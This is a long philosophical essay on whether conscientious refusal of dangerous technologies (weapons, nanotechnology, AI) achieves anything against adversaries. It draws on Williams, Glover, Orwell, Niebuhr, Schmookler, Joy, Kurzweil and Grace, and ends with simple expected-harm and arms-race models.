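# Does refusing a dangerous technology work against a powerful adversary?

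## Kinds of refusal and what counts as success

People, companies and states sometimes refuse to build, use, sell or possess a dangerous technology. Conscientious objectors have refused to carry weapons, scientists have left weapons programmes, and governments have given up arms they could have kept. Their critics tend to object that the technology arrives anyway and that people without scruples end up controlling it.

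In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no work, who opposes chemical warfare. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches it. If George declines, the job will go to another chemist who has no such qualms and will probably push the research harder. Whether it would be wrong for George to take the job is a different question from what declining it would achieve. People who argue about refusal often confuse the two, but a refusal may be right even if it achieves nothing, and an effective refusal may not be anyone's duty. Whether refusal works depends on who refuses, what they refuse, and what result counts as success.

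### Who refuses, and what they refuse

Abstention means declining to build, use, sell or possess a technology despite being able to. People who lack access to a technology can look as if they have renounced it, but a country with no uranium and no engineers is not abstaining when it doesn't build a bomb. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) describes several job seekers who chose not to use AI in their applications because they preferred employers not to use AI to screen them, a stance it calls reciprocal refusal. But some of them may have been rejecting tools that had never fully worked for them, so refusal and exclusion were hard to separate.

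What an abstainer can withhold depends on its position. A user can refuse to buy a product, and a worker can withhold skill and labour. A company can refuse to develop a product or to release it. A state can stop work throughout its territory but not in laboratories abroad. Each faces an adversary, meaning the party whose conduct the refusal must change or withstand. This may be a hostile neighbour for a state or a commercial rival for a company. George has two adversaries, the laboratory that wants to hire him and the keener chemist who wants the job.

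People can also refuse a technology at different stages, by declining to research it, build it, use it, or keep a stock of it. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that developers dropped or never began, separates the decision not to build a system from a user's decision not to adopt a finished one, and notes that researchers have paid less attention to the decision not to build. Refusing at the research stage leaves less for others to copy, whereas refusing only to use a weapon leaves the weapon in existence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a case at the use stage. Rival states that saw American AI as a severe threat might take extreme preventive action, so the United States could try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them. A government that followed this advice would restrain its use of the technology while continuing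 to build it, and anyone who thinks the danger lies in the building would hardly call that refusal.

People who refuse the same thing can differ in how much they will cooperate. Gene Sharp, in *A Study Of The Meanings Of Nonviolence*, records three positions among pacifists facing conscription, each of which denies the army something different. Some will not deal with the draft authorities at all, even to claim a legal exemption. Others register and do civilian work instead of military service. A third group joins the army as medics but will not bear arms.

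A refusal may be public or silent. *Conscientious refusal* (2015) sets out the terms used by the political philosopher John Rawls, who reserved "civil disobedience" for illegal public protest, usually meant to change a law or policy. He used "conscientious refusal" for noncompliance with a legal order, which need not be public or aim at reform, and called it "conscientious evasion" when the refuser hides it from the authorities. The American writer Henry David Thoreau refused both publicly and silently. He publicised and explained his refusal to pay tax, but kept quiet about helping escaped slaves, because the aim was to get particular people to freedom and publicity would have endangered them. However, a silent refusal can't set an example for people who never hear of it. Williams similarly observes that George's situation is too private for his choice to set much of a precedent.

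A refusal may also be permanent or conditional. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), defines technological restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology, and contrasts this with mere delay. A conditional refusal lasts until something changes, such as a safety test becoming available or a rival deciding to go ahead.

### Treaties, bans and threats

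A technology may also go unbuilt because of a treaty or unilateral restraint. Under a treaty, each party gives something up in return for the others' promise to do the same. In unilateral restraint, a party holds back without first getting such a promise, which is why critics call it naive but seldom say the same of treaties.

A legal ban uses the threat of punishment to deter people who would otherwise go ahead. Sharp leaves legislation out of his classification of nonviolence because it is backed by prison and execution. A ban can also be a form of abstention. If a government outlaws a technology at home while its rivals carry on, it abstains in relation to those rivals but coerces its own citizens.

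The hardest case to separate is restraint backed by a threat to resume. If one state tells another that it will stay disarmed only for as long as the other does, the other may hold back solely because it fears a renewed race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* describes a similar case, in which armed opponents leave each other alone out of fear, as in the Cold War. Most pacifists decline to call this peace because the hostile intent remains. An abstainer that keeps its factories and engineers could resume whether or not it says so. If a rival then holds back, an observer may be unable to tell whether the example or the unspoken threat was responsible.

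### Pacifism, nonresistance and noncooperation

The longest-running arguments about refusal concern war, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines pacifism as a commitment to peace and opposition to war. The word covers views ranging from nonviolence in all of life to a narrower objection to warfare. The historian Martin Ceadel uses "pacifists" only for people who hold that taking part in war is always wrong. He uses "pacificists", with an extra syllable, for people who work to abolish war but accept that until they succeed, force may be legitimate in self-defence or to uphold international law. Most peace campaigners have been pacificists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the distinction has not won wide acceptance, and in ordinary English "pacifism" covers both positions.

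The distinction between rejecting all wars and rejecting only some is still useful, because the familiar objection that pacifists would have let Hitler win applies only to the first position. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell both considered themselves pacifists, and both supported the war against Nazi Germany. Russell thought that some wars, though very few, were worth fighting. The peace scholar David Cortright's position is closer to refusing a technology, because he rejects nuclear war absolutely and other wars conditionally. Sharp classes this position as "selective nonviolence", along with that of socialists who refused to fight in the First World War but would have fought in a revolution. Somebody can therefore refuse one weapon without objecting to weapons in general, and most people who decline to build a dangerous technology are in that position.

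Pacifists also disagree about how to respond to an attack. Nonresistance means refusing to use any force against an attacker. The Mennonites and the Amish, Sharp's main examples, give up nonviolent pressure as well. They pay their taxes, hold no office, stay out of the courts, and suffer oppression as part of their religious duty. They aim to remain true to their beliefs, and many of them doubt that the wider world can be reformed.

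Noncooperation is withholding the work, obedience or supplies that an adversary needs. Sharp (1990) argues in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that rulers have no power of their own. They draw it from their accepted authority, the number of people who serve them, those people's skills, habits of obedience, material resources, and the capacity to punish, all of which depend on continued cooperation. Even repression needs police who turn up for work. If enough people withdraw their cooperation and keep refusing despite punishment, nobody carries out the ruler's orders. Sharp argues that the ruler's will fails in proportion to how many people disobey, how many institutions join them, and how far the ruler depends on them.

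Unlike a nonresistant, a noncooperator tries to take away the adversary's means. A chemist who turns down a weapons job avoids taking part in the work, but the laboratory loses only one applicant. If every competent chemist turned it down, the laboratory could do no research. Each chemist's act is the same in both cases, but it puts pressure on the laboratory only when so many refuse that it can't find someone else.

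### Principle and strategy

Principled abstention means refusing to take part because one believes it is wrong, whatever the result. Strategic abstention means refusing because one expects a better result. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), a study at an American research university, shows the difference on a small scale among students deciding whether to use AI. Of those who answered the open-ended questions, 13.0% rejected AI outright on ethical, environmental or epistemic grounds. They decided before weighing costs and benefits, and the assignment, the teacher's policy or a looming deadline did not change their decision. Other students, whom the study labels strategic, decided task by task whether the tool served their purpose.

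Whether a refusal is principled or strategic does not determine whether it is permanent or temporary. A pacifist may object on principle to one particular war and to no other. Someone who cares only about results may adopt an absolute rule against war because they think people who allow themselves exceptions will make too many. Motives also mix within movements. According to Sharp, nonviolent struggles have far more often than not been waged by people with no principled commitment to nonviolence. They chose it because they thought it gave them a better chance of winning.

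At the other end is the Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy. His 1896 *Letter to Ernest Crosby on Non-Resistance* takes up the case that opponents always put to him, in which a robber is about to kill a child and a bystander can save the child only by killing the robber. Tolstoy allows the bystander to plead, or to put his own body in the way, but not to kill. Part of his reason is religious. He compares a person to a mason whose master has told him to build a wall. The mason should not tear it down just because other masons, who know as little of the whole plan as he does, think the building would benefit. Tolstoy's other reason is that the bystander cannot know enough to justify killing. If he shoots, he is certainly killing, but until the last moment he does not know that the robber would have killed, and he cannot know what would have become of either life afterwards. Since we know our duty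 and cannot know the outcome, Tolstoy concludes, we should "do what is right, and let come what may".

Telling someone who reasons like this that their refusal will fail gives them no reason to change their mind, because they didn't justify the refusal by claiming it would succeed.

The argument about knowledge is the weaker half. A bystander who sees the raised knife lacks certainty but has excellent evidence, and people act on less every day. Tolstoy also made predictions himself. *The Kingdom of God is Within You* maintains that oppressed people who overthrow a government by force only make their own position worse. His *Letter to the Liberals* calls violent revolt "not only immoral, but also irrational and ineffective" and rates the liberals' struggle within the law as less effective still. These are claims about what works, so historical evidence is relevant to them. Sharp places Tolstoy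 among those who hope to change others by goodwill and example, not among the nonresistants, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him as an advocate of nonresistance. On either reading, he expected refusal to achieve something, though his case for it did not depend on that.

For everyone else, it matters whether refusal works. The child has a stake in the outcome and never agreed to the principle. Citizens whose government disarms will live with the consequences whether or not they share its reasons, and a strategic abstainer whose refusal achieves nothing has no other defence for it. Even a convinced Tolstoyan can choose whether to refuse quietly or publicly, alone or with his whole profession, and his principle allows him to choose the way that does more good.

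### Four measures of success

Partisans of refusal and their critics often talk past each other because they have different results in mind. Four are worth separating:

1. The technology is slowed or prevented. Delay counts, though for less than prevention, and its worth depends on what people do with the time.
2. The adversary changes its conduct. A rival may stop too, an employer may drop a contract, or an occupier may give up a policy.
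3. The abstainer survives and keeps what it values. Survival alone is not enough here. Rousseau mocked the peace of Ulysses' companions in the Cyclops' cave, who sat undisturbed while they waited to be eaten.
4. The abstainer avoids complicity, meaning a share in the responsibility for harm to which it would otherwise have contributed.

Judging success on the first three means comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, and the choice of comparison can decide the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that critics of pacifism wrongly compare war with doing nothing, when most pacifists propose organised nonviolent action. A fair judgment of refusal likewise has to consider what the abstainer did with the effort it saved and what it could have done by taking part. Judging whether it avoided complicity takes much less guesswork, because that depends mainly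 on its own conduct. An abstainer can avoid complicity immediately and without anyone's help, which is a good reason not to treat doing so as evidence of success on the other three.

Suppose George declines and everything goes as his older colleague predicted. The laboratory hires someone else, and the research goes on, perhaps faster than it would have with George. He keeps his convictions, but his family stays short of money, so the result on the third measure is mixed. He has no part in making the weapons. If he had taken the job and worked slowly, he might have held the research back a little, but he would have helped make chemical weapons.

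## The argument that refusal leaves the field to those with ill intent

George's older colleague wants him in the laboratory because a keener chemist would do more harm there. Critics of refusal have made the same argument about nations at war and about whole fields of science, saying that if decent people stay out, other people win. The best-known versions come from the early 1940s, when pacifists in Britain and America had to explain what they would do about Hitler.

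### Niebuhr and Orwell on the war against Hitler

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, converted to pacifism and then abandoned it between the wars, as Ceadel notes in *Christian Pacifism in the Era of Two World Wars*. In 1940 he opened a book with the essay "Why the Christian Church Is Not Pacifist", in which he attacked liberal Christians who hoped that nations could already live by the peace of the Kingdom of God. In a passage quoted in Crisis Magazine's *Why the Church Is Not Pacifist* (1984), he argued that this hope ends in "placing a premium upon surrender to evil", because every course other than surrender carries some risk of conflict. People who rule out that risk have to give way to anyone willing to take it. According to Providence (2020), he applied this to foreign policy, arguing that a scrupulous detachment from the world might let greater injustices triumph,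 whatever America's own faults.

*Reinhold Niebuhr's Christian Realism/Christian Idealism* explains that Niebuhr rejected the pragmatic pacifism of his fellow liberals, who offered it as a way to get results. He valued absolute pacifists as witnesses to an ideal of love without coercion, so long as they never claimed to have a political strategy. Niebuhr (1941), in *Christian Faith and the World Crisis*, gives a reason for treating the two differently: a person may sacrifice his own interests, but a policy of submission sacrifices other people's. He was harsher about clergymen who expected religious life to carry on as usual whoever won. The Layman quotes him on those who live "like parasites on the liberties which others fight to secure for them".

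The English writer George Orwell made the same complaint more bluntly. In his *London Letter* (1942) for the American magazine *Partisan Review*, he wrote that there was no real answer to the charge that pacifism is "objectively pro-Fascist", meaning that it helps fascism whatever the pacifist intends. When several pacifists wrote in to protest, Orwell (1942) replied in *War and Pacifism* that the charge was elementary common sense, because anyone who hampers one side's war effort helps the other. He added that nobody in Britain could stand outside the war, since even pacifists ate food that sailors risked their lives to bring.

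One of the protesters, D. S. Savage, pointed out that a German or Japanese pacifist would then be "objectively pro-British". Orwell agreed, and wrote that this was why both governments suppressed pacifism at home, with beheading as a possible penalty, and encouraged it abroad. The Germans ran a fake "freedom" radio station whose pacifist propaganda he could not tell apart from the British kind. Pacifist propaganda can work only in countries that allow some freedom of speech, so it weakens those countries but not dictatorships. This is a stronger point than the slogan, because a movement could impartially urge everyone to lay down their arms and still disarm only one side.

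Orwell partly took the charge back in his column in the London weekly *Tribune* on 8 December 1944, which Student Activism's *Orwell Repudiates "Pacifism Is Objectively Pro-Fascist"* (2010) reproduces. He admitted having used the argument more than once and now called it dishonest, because it ignores motives, which help to predict what people will do. For example, whether a pacifist with access to military secrets would sell them to a German agent depends on whether he secretly favours the Nazis or hates them. Orwell withdrew the suggestion that pacifists were on Hitler's side, but he did not say that obstructing the war effort was harmless.

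### Schmookler's tribes

Orwell was writing about one war. Andrew Schmookler, in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), turned the argument into a theory of how civilisation developed. Imagine several tribes living within reach of one another. If all of them choose peace, all can have it. But if a single tribe is bent on conquest, its neighbours face four possible outcomes, and he finds historical examples of each:

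- The aggressor destroys them, as British settlement virtually destroyed the native cultures of Australia.
- It absorbs and transforms them. In Ceylon the British turned wild hill country into estates worked by labourers from India.
- They withdraw somewhere remote, as some Amazonian peoples did.
- They imitate the aggressor in order to resist it. Japan industrialised in the nineteenth century after watching European powers divide up the rest of Asia.

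Schmookler argues that the aggressor's way of life spreads in every case. Either the conqueror carries it into new territory, including land that a tribe has fled, or the defenders adopt it. This can happen even if nobody wants it and human nature is not especially wicked, as long as no authority stands above the tribes and one of them is aggressive. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, who had given up war before armed invaders arrived in 1835, are a real example of the peaceful tribe.

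Schmookler's theory covers a very long period. He allows that weaker societies may survive beside stronger ones for generations, even centuries, and that remoteness gives them more time. A people who lived peacefully for three hundred years before a conqueror reached them would fit his theory, though few of them would have considered their way of life a failure.

Schmookler doesn't conclude that every tribe should arm, because arming saves a tribe but makes it more like its enemy. He proposes an order above the tribes, made of systems that "use power to disarm power". In *Better Human Story # 5*, Schmookler (2017) still held that the answer was to reduce and finally end the anarchy among societies.

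### Joy and Kurzweil on relinquishing technologies

In 2000 the argument moved from war to research. In the *Wired* article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of individual atoms. He was most frightened of self-replication, because an engineered germ or a microscopic machine, unlike a bomb, could go on copying itself after its release. He proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Because he did not expect goodwill to be enough, he wanted verification on an unprecedented scale, and he wanted scientists to take an ethical oath and report colleagues who broke it.

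The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to these dangers and shared his fears, but in *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology is the inevitable result of a trend towards smaller devices in every branch of technology. Many separate projects pursue it for different reasons, so there is no central effort to halt. In his view, companies and countries that dropped out would be committing economic suicide. Development would continue underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on the deadly expertise.

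Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers should not build machines able to replicate in the natural environment. He also liked a design in which replicating machines would have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server.

A terrorist who defied a ban on nanotechnology would presumably ignore the Foresight guideline too. Kurzweil therefore can't believe that renouncing something is pointless whenever the worst people won't join in. His position makes sense if the aim is to keep responsible experts in the field, where they can build defences against whatever the terrorists make. Joy thought such defences would be as dangerous as the weapons, which explains much of their disagreement.

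### The four premises

Put in general terms, the critics' argument has four premises:

1. The technology will come anyway, whether or not the abstainer takes part.
2. The people who then build or hold it will be worse than those who refused.
3. If better people possess it, that protects everyone against the worse ones.
4. The better people stay better once they take part, and they do not speed up the danger.

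The critics conclude that refusal makes the outcome worse, and that decent people should take part.

Niebuhr and Orwell hardly needed to argue that the danger would come, because the German army had already overrun much of Europe. Their case rested on the claims that Nazi rule would be far worse than what it replaced and that armed resistance could stop it. It also required Britain and America to remain better than Nazi Germany, which is a modest requirement. Orwell's slogan by itself does not depend on either side being better. A German pacifist also helps the other side, so the slogan is a reason to fight only for someone who already knows which side deserves to win.

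Kurzweil needed all four premises. He was writing about machines nobody had built, so he had to show that somebody would build them. He also had to show that responsible engineers could defend against irresponsible ones without becoming a danger themselves. Schmookler accepts that power will spread and that the most aggressive will spread it. He agrees that a tribe can save itself by arming, but says that arming changes the tribe, which is why his book ends with a call for world order.

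### Whether the technology comes anyway

The boldest support for inevitability is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which Sandberg discusses in *Differential Technology Development*. Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. Sandberg's examples include the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991.

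Babbage's machine also shows why the conjecture is of little use to anyone deciding whether to refuse a technology. The engineering of his day was probably precise enough to build the machine, yet nobody did for about 170 years. The conjecture gives no dates, so it would hold equally well if a dangerous weapon arrived next year or in the twenty-third century. Those are entirely different prospects for someone worried about a present enemy. The conjecture also doesn't specify who gets the technology first.

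Over shorter periods, people leave many technologies undeveloped. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists technologies that she thinks have substantial economic value but that people have pursued far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, geoengineering, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population) and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people usually assume.

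Some of her examples, such as fracking and nuclear weapons, are weak because companies and governments have pursued them vigorously. Nuclear power grew far less than planners expected but did not disappear. The US Atomic Energy Commission forecast in 1973 that nuclear power would supply more than half of American electricity by 2000, but its share has been about a fifth since the late 1980s. Her best example is human genetic modification. It might make a country more competitive, yet many countries with different cultures barely pursue it, even though they have no explicit agreement to hold back. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

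Sandberg also gives examples of restrictions that failed. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban, but margarine survived. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and failed because code crosses borders easily. Decades of drug prohibition have held back scientific research on the drugs more than their manufacture, and criminals have invented new drugs. When Congress cut off federal money for most research on embryonic stem cells, private funders and states paid for it instead.

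He draws a rough pattern from these and the successes. Bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority controls the decision. They tend to fail when people badly want the technology and can make it cheaply in small, hidden places. No ban in his survey was completely effective. By this pattern, Joy's own description of the three technologies he most wanted people to relinquish puts them among the hardest to suppress. Joy wrote that ideas don't need mining and refining as uranium does, and that anyone can copy them.

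Most of Grace's and Sandberg's successes were also partly due to law. They disprove the claim that a valuable technology always arrives promptly, but they don't show that one person's refusal would have stopped it. One applicant among hundreds can say with more justification that the technology will come anyway. A company that controls a scarce component can't use that excuse, because the technology's arrival may depend on what the company does.

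### Who is left when the scrupulous leave

The reasoning behind the second premise is that if people leave a field because of their scruples, those who remain will on average have fewer. Orwell's remark about free speech extends this to countries, since appeals to conscience reach only people who are free to hear and act on them. The blogger Scott Alexander has applied it to artificial intelligence. As Grace summarises him, campaigners for slower progress would mainly slow the United States and discourage the most careful companies, so reckless ones would develop the technology first.

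"Worse" means different things in these arguments. The Nazis in Niebuhr's argument intended harm, while the reckless companies in Alexander's might only be careless. A government may deter an enemy who means harm by threatening retaliation, but threats have little effect on a careless laboratory that doesn't expect an accident. Giving that laboratory better safety methods might do more good.

The people who stay may also be less bad than those who left imagine. Grace recounts conversations about a foreign country that wins a race to build advanced AI and gets it to do what its builders intend. She asks whether foreign values would really produce a worse future than local ones. Her friends answer that the rival might be more foolish and might permanently lock in its current values. Neither side has much evidence, and someone who gives up a refusal for this reason is relying heavily on a guess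 about strangers. Even if the guess is correct, how much the refusal helps those strangers depends on whether someone else takes the abstainer's place.

### Whether possession protects

The critics' argument is much more convincing when the good side would have something that protects people, as a vaccine does against a germ, rather than a second stock of the germ. Sandberg recommends a policy along these lines called differential technology development, which speeds up technologies that reduce risk and delays those that increase it. He finds an early version in China's Warring States period, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to make aggression impractical by spreading knowledge of defensive warfare and helping cities under attack.

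Having the same weapon as an enemy can also protect a defender through deterrence, because an enemy who expects retaliation may hold back. But this works only if the defender knows who attacked and the attacker has something to lose. It may not work against the terrorists Kurzweil was worried about, who may be hard to find and willing to die.

So Kurzweil relied on active defences, and he used computer viruses as his test case. When they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they infected. Defences developed alongside them, and Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit from computers and communications. He answered the objection that computer viruses don't kill people by saying that deadlier threats would provoke a much stronger response. They probably would, but a stronger response might still fail to produce a defence. Makers of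 antivirus software can also learn from successful attacks, whereas the first successful attack with a lethal germ might be catastrophic.

Joy feared the defences themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed an active shield of tiny machines that would guard the living world against dangerous replicators, much as an immune system guards the body. Joy pointed out that immune systems sometimes attack the body, and that nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the living world. He added that any shield against these technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. That claim is too strong as a general rule, since vaccines are safer than epidemics. It is more plausible when the defender has to build the same kind of self-replicating machine as the attacker.

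A weapon can also go wrong in the hands of people with good intentions. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, the physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Their leader, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was concerned enough to arrange for a possible evacuation of part of New Mexico. The physicist Edward Teller later dismissed the danger of igniting the atmosphere altogether, but at the time they believed that a small risk remained, and being on the right side of the war did not reduce it.

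Grace uses simple games to show how much this kind of risk matters. In an ordinary arms race, suppose that building weapons costs one unit and that a side which builds alone takes everything the other has, worth ten. Each side then does better by building, whatever its rival does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is an even chance that both sides lose everything. On average, your side's result is:

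| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---:|---:|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

The best choice is now to do whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, building loses you one unit on average, and if the rival builds, building as well cuts your loss from ten to six. With the same stakes, building is better whatever the rival does when the chance of destruction is below 45%. Above 90%, it is never better, even if the rival is certain to build. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and real governments don't know the odds. But two people who agree about how wicked the rival is can still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is to its owner.

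In her more elaborate model, a side can gain protection without possessing the technology. Two sides racing to build advanced AI divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of each side's safety work also benefits the other. In one version, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival spends nothing on safety. The other side should still work entirely on safety, even though it then has no chance of winning, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. If the rival ignored the safety research, however, the side that gave up the race would get nothing in return.

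### Whether good people stay good

Savage thought the war was already changing his own side. In *Pacifism and the War* (Savage, Woodcock and colleagues, 1942), he listed the marks of fascism, including the loss of minority liberties, imposed discipline and state pressure on intellectual life, and found all of them in wartime Britain. He argued that war demands totalitarian organisation, and that Britain therefore had to take the same measures as Germany but called them democracy. In his part of *War and Pacifism* (1942), he concluded that people defend democracy best by defending their own liberties where they live.

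Savage was right that the war gave the British state powers it would never have had in peacetime, as Schmookler's account of imitation would predict. But he was free to publish his attack on the war, and British pacifists had their own periodicals. In 1944 Orwell could use a London newspaper column to accuse every political camp in the country of dishonesty. Britain had become more like its enemy but was still very different from it, which was enough for Niebuhr's and Orwell's arguments.

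The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a more troubling case. According to Joy, Oppenheimer worked hard on it because Hitler might get the bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and at a meeting soon afterwards some of the physicists suggested stopping. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the United Nations, soon to be founded, ought to know that such weapons existed. Joy finds this reason strange and suspects that the real cause was momentum, since the first test was so close. Within a month of the test, the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had hydrogen bombs.

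Joy can only guess at Oppenheimer's motives, and Soviet scientists might have built a bomb whatever the Americans did. The order of events still damages the fourth premise. The Manhattan Project scientists joined to guard against Germany, but the work continued after Germany collapsed and produced a weapon that the United States used against Japan. The scientists had not become wicked, but their good reasons for joining did not determine how the bomb was used.

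A more general objection is that every side thinks it is the good one. In his 1944 column, Orwell noticed that Communists were using his old argument to attack Trotskyists. They said that criticising the Soviet Union helped Hitler, and therefore Trotskyism was fascism. Anyone can make the argument, because each speaker decides who is good and who is bad. If two rivals both reason that they must build the weapon before the other does, both will build it, and at least one of them is wrong about being better. Grace makes the related complaint that people who ask what happens if "we" slow down usually mean the United States or their own circle. She points out that if fear of China is all that stops Washington from restraining AI, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

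The objection shows that a side's confidence in its own virtue is not evidence of that virtue, since the other side is just as confident. One side can still be worse. Nazi Germany was worse than Britain, however sincerely its supporters believed the opposite. Orwell had better evidence when he compared what each government did to its pacifists, because people in neutral countries such as Sweden or Switzerland could have checked it.

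### The narrower argument that survives

The argument that refusal makes matters worse holds only under certain conditions. A hostile party must already have the technology, or be able to get it soon without the abstainer's help, and there must be evidence, which an outsider could check, that this party is worse than the abstainer. Having the technology must also offer some real defence against that party, and this benefit must outweigh the added risk of accidents and of a faster race. Finally, something other than good intentions must restrain the people who take part, such as a parliament that can dismiss them or an agreed point at which the work stops.

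Britain in 1940 came close to meeting all of these conditions. The Manhattan Project had a strong case while its scientists feared a German bomb, but a much weaker one after Germany surrendered in May 1945. For a self-replicating germ that a terrorist might build, the argument gives good people a reason to work on vaccines and detection, but no reason to build the germ.

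## Would someone else do it anyway?

Whether a hostile party can get a technology without the abstainer's help depends largely on replacement, meaning that someone else does what the abstainer declined to do. George's older colleague is sure that the laboratory will fill the post whatever George decides. If he is right, refusing seems to change only who does the job. Philosophers argued against this excuse in the 1970s, and scientists, drug makers and software companies have tested it in practice.

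### George's integrity

Williams told George's story in 1973 as part of an attack on utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. A utilitarian would agree with the older colleague and tell George to take the job. Williams objects that this ignores most people's belief that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

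He connects this responsibility with integrity. In his sense, a person has integrity when their actions come from the convictions around which they have built their life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an effort to stop moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values and projects. Opposition to chemical warfare is one of George's convictions, and the utilitarian asks him to set it aside because a stranger happens not to share it. If the stranger withdrew his application, the utilitarian's advice might change completely, even though nothing about George would have changed.

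Williams's companion case is harder. Jim, a visitor to a small South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The soldiers' captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim kills one himself. Williams doubts that George should take the job, but he says only that the utilitarian answer in Jim's case, to kill the one villager, is not obvious.

Integrity might justify George's refusal even if the laboratory replaced him immediately, so appealing to it doesn't establish whether refusing works. Williams was also suspicious of people who defend a refusal by predicting distant benefits. He thought they often believed in those benefits only because the benefits supported the respectable answer.

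### Glover on making no difference

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would do it anyway in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main examples are a scientist who accepts work on chemical weapons and a government that sells arms to South Africa under apartheid. Both make this excuse, perhaps truthfully. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could usually say the same. Few people would accept the excuse from them, but anyone who judges acts by their results will find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

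Glover separates the excuse that someone else would do it anyway from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one plate of a hundred beans, so each has plainly harmed somebody. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each contributor is responsible for a share of the total, even if nobody could detect that share alone. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

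The principle rebuts the claim that one person's pollution or electricity use is negligible, but it doesn't rebut the argument made by George's colleague. An extra bandit leaves fewer beans, whereas George would only fill a post that another chemist would otherwise take. But this depends on the laboratory having a fixed number of posts. If it hires every good chemist it can find, it has one fewer when George stays away, so his work would account for a share of the harm.

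Another common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, finds this unhelpful. The fair question is what would happen if every chemist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and in that case not much would change. Ignoring what other people will do can be dangerous, since a state that disarms because it would be good if all states did may be the only one to disarm.

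Glover has more confidence in arguments from side effects. A chemist who turns down weapons research can do something useful instead, while the applicant who gets the job might not have done useful work otherwise. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A chemist who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubts that many people could keep the habit of lying out of the rest of their lives. But Glover also imagines a scientist with no influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work, for whom side effects may favour taking the job.

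Glover calls self-reinforcing side effects spirals. When people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence and sell too. One refusal may likewise persuade a few colleagues to refuse, and their refusals may persuade others, though Glover admits that nobody can reliably say where a spiral starts or how fast it will grow.

Finally, he considers people who refuse simply because they will not be the agent of evil. He names this attitude after the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can let the lie come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objects that keeping your own hands clean may harm other people. If Jim walks away, he has killed nobody, but nineteen people die whom he could have saved. Glover thinks we confuse admiring the character of someone who refuses with thinking the decision was right. He also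 grants that Solzhenitsyn's defiance probably did a great deal of good in Russia, but Solzhenitsyn was famous and his defiance was public, and neither is true of George.

### A simple calculation

A small model, offered only as an illustration, shows what George needs to know. Let *h* be the harm he would do in the job, *r* the harm his replacement would do, and *p* the chance that the laboratory finds a replacement. Taking the job causes harm *h*. Refusing leads to an expected harm of *p* × *r*, since an empty post does no harm. Refusing therefore lowers expected harm when

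*h* > *p* × *r*.

Suppose George would do 8 units of harm and the keener chemist 10. Refusing is then better if *p*, the chance of replacement, is below 80%. If the other chemist would do 40 units, the break-even chance falls to 20%. If he would do 8 or fewer, refusing never makes things worse, even if replacement is certain. Someone who takes the job can therefore claim to be limiting the damage only if a replacement is available and would do more harm than they would.

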